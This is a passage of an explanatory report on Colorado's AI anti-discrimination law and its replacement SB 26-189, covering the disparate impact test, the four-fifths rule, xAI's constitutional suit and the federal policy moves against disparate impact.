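The act's long list of characteristics includes race, sex, age, disability and religion, as well as limited proficiency in English, reproductive health and veteran status. But because the treatment or impact must be unlawful, a call centre whose software rejected people with poor English would presumably violate the act only if some other law forbade that. One could object that this reading makes the entry on English almost redundant, and courts usually try to give every word of a statute some effect, but no court had the chance to decide the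 question.

The act made two main exceptions. A company could use a system solely to test itself for discrimination, or solely to expand a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The second exception would cover software that finds where to advertise a vacancy so that more women see it. It would not obviously cover software that picks whom to hire, since hiring someone does not expand the pool. The exception also did not legalise anything that other laws prohibit, so an employer who relied on it to prefer one race could still face a federal lawsuit.

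### What companies would have had to do

The duties applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in, decisions in education, employment, finance, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The list did not include bail or sentencing.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks CVs to 30 employers in Colorado. As the developer, it would have had to:

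1. Take reasonable care to protect Colorado residents from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination.
2. Give each employer documents on the software's purpose, training data and limitations, how the company had tested it for discrimination, and what it had done about the risks.
3. Publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed those risks.
4. Tell the attorney general and all known customers within 90 days if it discovered that the software had caused discrimination or probably had.

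The employers, as deployers, would have needed a risk management programme and a yearly impact assessment, though the act excused some with fewer than 50 staff. They would also have had to tell applicants about the software, explain rejections, and offer an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, and he had to presume that a company that met these requirements had taken reasonable care unless he could show otherwise.

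The hard part would have been recognising an unlawful impact. If the software advanced 40% of men and 28% of women, the developer could not tell from those figures whether the gap was lawful, because one employer might be able to justify it for one vacancy while another could not. To judge the risk, the developer would have had to apply the American test for disparate impact.

### The disparate impact test

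The legal test comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). A power company in North Carolina required a high school diploma or a pass in two general tests for its better jobs. In 1960, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees without diplomas who had joined before the requirement were doing the same jobs satisfactorily. The Supreme Court held that Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers employment, forbids requirements that exclude Black applicants and have no demonstrable relation to the work, even if the employer means no harm.

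Congress wrote the test into Title VII in 1991. It has three steps:

1. The claimant must show that a particular employment practice causes a disparity by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the claimant can win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the employer's purpose and that the employer refuses to adopt it.

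The first step is difficult when a model combines hundreds of inputs, because the claimant may be unable to say which of them causes the disparity. Under the statute, she can treat the whole process as one practice if its elements cannot be separated for analysis. At the second step, the employer would need evidence that the scores relate to the job. A match with its past recruiters' decisions would be weak evidence, since Amazon's models could reproduce such decisions and still score women lower.

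At the third step, an American claimant has to find the alternative, whereas the European test described earlier requires the company to show that its practice goes no further than necessary. For software, finding an alternative usually means building another model, which the claimant can hardly do without the employer's data.

### The four-fifths rule

Title VII does not specify how large a disparity must be. In 1978 the federal agencies that enforced employment law adopted joint guidelines on staff selection, which include a rule of thumb based on the adverse impact ratio that lenders also use. The agencies would generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of a disparate impact if it was below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate. The table applies this rule to three invented employers and also gives the Z statistic from the section on job adverts. A Z statistic above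 1.96 indicates a significant difference.

| Applicants | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 men, 200 women | 120 (40%) | 56 (28%) | 0.70 | 2.8 |
| 10 men, 10 women | 5 (50%) | 3 (30%) | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 men, 10,000 women | 5,000 (50%) | 4,500 (45%) | 0.90 | 7.1 |

The first employer fails on both counts. The second has the lowest ratio, but a difference of two people could easily be due to chance. The third passes the four-fifths rule, although its gap is almost certainly not due to chance and about 500 more women would have been selected at the men's rate. The guidelines warn against relying on small numbers and allow a smaller gap to count if it is significant both statistically and in practice.

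The ratio also depends on whether we count successes or failures. If a lender approved 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio would be 0.92, well above the rule's threshold, but the lender would refuse the second group five times as often as the first. Passing the rule therefore does not prove that the lender acted legally, and failing it establishes only the first step of a claimant's case.

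Suppose the first employer tries a second model, which advances 111 men (37%) and 65 women (32.5%), an impact ratio of 0.88. Both models advance 176 people, and the people they pick do equally well at work. If the employer knew about the second model but insisted on using the first, a claimant could use this at the third step. Lenders' experience suggests that such alternatives often exist.

### The suit by xAI

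On 9 April 2026 xAI, which develops the Grok chatbot, sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, in federal court. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the company brought six constitutional claims, based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection. xAI alleged that SB 24-205 forced developers to give up objectivity and promote the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It also objected that the exception for diversity wrote discrimination into the law.

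The US government applied to join the case on xAI's side on 24 April, and the court allowed it the same day. In its press release, the Justice Department (2026) argued that Colorado violated equal protection by making companies prevent unintentional race and sex disparities and by excusing some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

Three days later a magistrate judge suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request. Because Colorado had agreed, the order does not show that the judge thought xAI would win. xAI must request a preliminary injunction, which would block enforcement while the case continues, within 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules. The attorney general cannot investigate or punish violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on that request.

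The order also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session. Legislators introduced one, SB 26-189, on 1 May. The House passed it by 57 votes to 6, and the Senate gave it final approval by 34 to 1 (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). Governor Jared Polis signed it on 14 May.

As of 16 November, the docket still showed no request for an injunction. xAI may have to amend its complaint because it challenges a definition and an exception that the new law does not contain.

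### Does preventing unequal results require unequal treatment?

The constitutional argument could apply to any law against disparate impact, not only Colorado's. The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states from denying anyone the equal protection of the laws, and courts rarely let states classify people by race. The amendment does not bind private companies, so the government objects to what Colorado would have pushed them to do.

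The government argues that a company that must watch for discrimination will compare its results by group, and almost any set of results will show some gaps. No court has yet ruled on which gaps are unlawful, so a cautious company will try to remove them all. A simple way to do so is to adjust scores or thresholds by race, and the government says that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". The hypothetical bank made this kind of adjustment when it set a lower threshold for group B.

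The Supreme Court took a similar concern seriously in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The court held that this was disparate treatment, and that an employer may take such a step only with a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Justice Antonin Scalia added that disparate impact law places "a racial thumb on the scales", and that the court would eventually have to decide whether it is constitutional, which the court has not yet done.

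Defenders of such laws can answer that the disparate-impact test does not require equal results. An employer may keep a practice that has a disparate impact if it is necessary and no suitable alternative exists. The 1991 act that wrote the test into Title VII also forbids employers to use different cutoffs on employment tests by race or sex, so an employer cannot lawfully address a disparity by giving women a lower cutoff. The Justice Department could reply that companies respond to the risk of a lawsuit as well as to what the law requires. That is plausible, but how often companies overcorrect is an empirical question. Many of the lenders' precautions described earlier were also meant to avoid disparate treatment.

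A second answer is that a company can often reduce a disparity without using anyone's race or sex in a decision. In the example above, the second model applies one formula and one threshold to everybody. It still advances nine fewer men than the first, and a man who lost out could complain that the employer chose the model because of its effect on men and women. In Scalia's terms, the employer would still have put a thumb on the scales, but only once, when it chose the model, rather than each time it assessed an applicant.

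Courts have not settled whether that difference matters in law. In 2023 a federal appeals court upheld a selective Virginia school's new admissions policy, which did not consider individual applicants' race, although critics said the school had adopted it to change the racial mix. The Supreme Court's refusal to review the decision helps the defenders but does not set a precedent. They also argue on moral grounds that if two models are equally accurate, no applicant has a special claim to be judged by the one that happens to favour him.

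A third answer is that some gaps come from faulty measurement. Changing the hospital score's target reduced the racial gap and made the score better suited to its purpose, without sacrificing one patient's legitimate claim to another's. The government's argument is weakest here, because the unequal results came from treating equally sick patients unequally. But this answer does not cover a gap that remains when the records are accurate and the target is right. For that gap, the answer has to rest on the defence of business necessity.

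The exception for diversity was harder to defend because it treated discrimination more leniently when the aim was to help particular groups. Colorado could have argued that the exception covered only outreach, which brings in new applicants without rejecting anyone. That reading is narrower than the government's and fits the phrase about expanding a pool more naturally.

xAI's free speech claim raises a separate issue. The old law exempted chatbots that merely gave information and recommendations, but only if the operator had a policy against "discriminatory or harmful" content. A company could object that the state was rewarding it for restricting what its chatbot may express. The replacement instead exempts chatbots whose operators neither intend nor allow their output to be used in important decisions, a condition that has nothing to do with opinions.

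### What the new law drops and keeps

The replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Davis Polk (2026), a law firm, lists the duty of reasonable care, risk management programmes and impact assessments among the parts that legislators removed. The main differences are:

| | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
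| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care | Only under existing discrimination law |
| Risks the developer must disclose | Known or reasonably foreseeable | Known |
| Yearly impact assessment | Yes | No |
| After an unfavourable decision | Reasons, correction of data, appeal | Description of the software's role within 30 days, correction of data, review on request |
| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
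| Enforcement of the act | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem (until 2030) |

The new act relies on existing law to forbid discrimination. It confirms that developers and deployers can be liable under state laws such as the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, and that complying with the new duties is no defence. A court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer. The developer is liable only if the deployer used the software in a way the developer intended, marketed or agreed to. A contract cannot make one company pay for the other's discrimination. In Colorado, these rules settle much of the question about suppliers' liability that *Mobley v. Workday* raises under federal law.

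Suppose a woman applies for a job in Denver and the employer's software ranks her too low for an interview. The employer must tell her what role the software played and, if she asks, name the product, its developer and the kinds of personal data it used. She can correct errors in that data, but not the score. If she suspects sex discrimination, she can sue under the older law. But neither the employer nor the developer has to give her the selection rates of men and women, which she would need to show a disparate impact. She knows more than the women to whom Facebook does not show a job advert, but less than ProPublica knew about COMPAS.

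The change from "reasonably foreseeable" to "known" risks may matter more than the missing definition. A developer that never tests its software for racial gaps does not know of any, so it has none to disclose. Under the old law, it could have been at fault for not looking. Existing discrimination law still gives it some reason to test, because a customer's applicants may sue. It may also have a reason not to test, if it fears the results would be used as evidence against it.

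The new act would not apply to most of the systems in the earlier sections. It covers credit scores and hiring software, but excludes advertising, and therefore Facebook's delivery of job adverts. Most of its duties do not apply to hospitals and health insurers covered by federal privacy law, except when they act as employers, so the hospital risk score would be mostly exempt. The act covers decisions on public benefits, but a city with a model like Smart Check might try to use its exclusion for fraud prevention.

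### The rules on human involvement

The act applies only where software "materially influences" a decision. Colorado's attorney general must adopt rules on notices and consumer rights by 1 January 2027 and may also clarify that phrase. He filed a first draft on 11 August 2026, according to his office's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two versions for comment. In both, the state would presume that a score influenced a decision if it concerned the applicant, the decision-maker saw it, and the decision agreed with it. They differ in how a company could rebut this:

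- Under the first version, a score escapes the law only if its impact was trivial. The company could show, for example, that a recruiter recorded her own judgement before she saw the score.
- Under the second, a score also escapes if it was not a substantial factor. The company could show that a recruiter with enough knowledge and authority had independently reviewed substantial other information, and that this information supported the decision.

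The University of Washington's hiring experiment is a reason to prefer the first version. If an employer's recruiters followed recommendations as closely as the experiment's participants did, the employer might avoid the law under the second version by pointing to the CVs as other information. The first version would at least require evidence that a recruiter had made up her mind without the software.

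The same problem affects the right to human review. The act requires a trained reviewer who has the authority to change the decision, considers the primary evidence and "does not default to the system output". An employer can easily document reviewers' training and authority, but to find out whether they default to the software's recommendations, it would need to compare their decisions with those recommendations.

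The department also asked whether developers should have to disclose their tests, or admit that they had done none. Such a rule would remove much of the advantage of not testing.

The attorney general's office issued a revised draft on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups wanted more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the rules should apply no earlier than twelve months after publication, and called for a narrower presumption of influence. The office had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw pointed out that this promise would not bind the office later. The Electronic Privacy Information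 Center (EPIC) and two other consumer groups instead asked for stronger rules.

In late November the act was still due to start on 1 January (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). Companies will then have to comply, but the order in the xAI case delays any penalty. Under the order's wording, the attorney general could not pursue a violation committed in early January even if he later defeated xAI's request. The order does not stop a rejected applicant from suing under existing discrimination law.

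### Federal action against disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give disparate impact the lowest possible priority in enforcement. The changes to lending and health care rules described earlier came afterwards, and in 2026 the administration turned to employment. The Justice Department issued an opinion on Title VII on 9 June. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII against private employers, plans to withdraw its guidelines on selecting staff, the source of the four-fifths rule.

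Neither step can repeal the disparate impact test. Federal agencies generally follow the Justice Department's legal opinions, but courts don't have to, and the test is part of a statute that only Congress can change. A court could strike down the test as unconstitutional, but a department opinion does not. Employees can bring their own disparate impact lawsuits under Title VII, which patients cannot do under Title VI, so a change in federal policy has less effect on employment than on hospitals.

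The guidelines have never bound the courts, though judges have often consulted them. Without them, a claimant could still rely on statistical significance. Supporters of the withdrawal can argue that a fixed ratio encourages employers to hire by numbers until they reach 80%. But employers would also lose the guidelines' explanation of how to show that a test is related to the job, so a company that wants to defend its hiring software would have less official advice on what evidence to collect.

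In December 2025, the president ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that make companies alter truthful AI outputs. The order gave Colorado's law as an example of one that might force models to produce false results. In July 2026, the FTC proposed a policy statement on the accuracy of AI.

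This concern makes sense for a chatbot that has learned to deny that women are overrepresented in an occupation, as some did in the test of difference awareness. It is harder to apply to a risk score. A developer who changes a score's target from cost to illness is not replacing a truth with a falsehood, nor is an employer who picks the fairer of two equally accurate models.

Even someone who opposes Colorado's law could doubt that an agency can override a state law by declaring it deceptive when Congress has passed no law to that effect. An AI company might also worry that a federal standard of accuracy would expose it to complaints about every wrong answer.

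A policy statement, even a final one, describes how an agency intends to use its powers. It does not bind states or courts, so Colorado could keep enforcing its discrimination law unless a court or Congress stopped it. A company that received conflicting demands from the FTC and the state would have to ask a court which one to follow.
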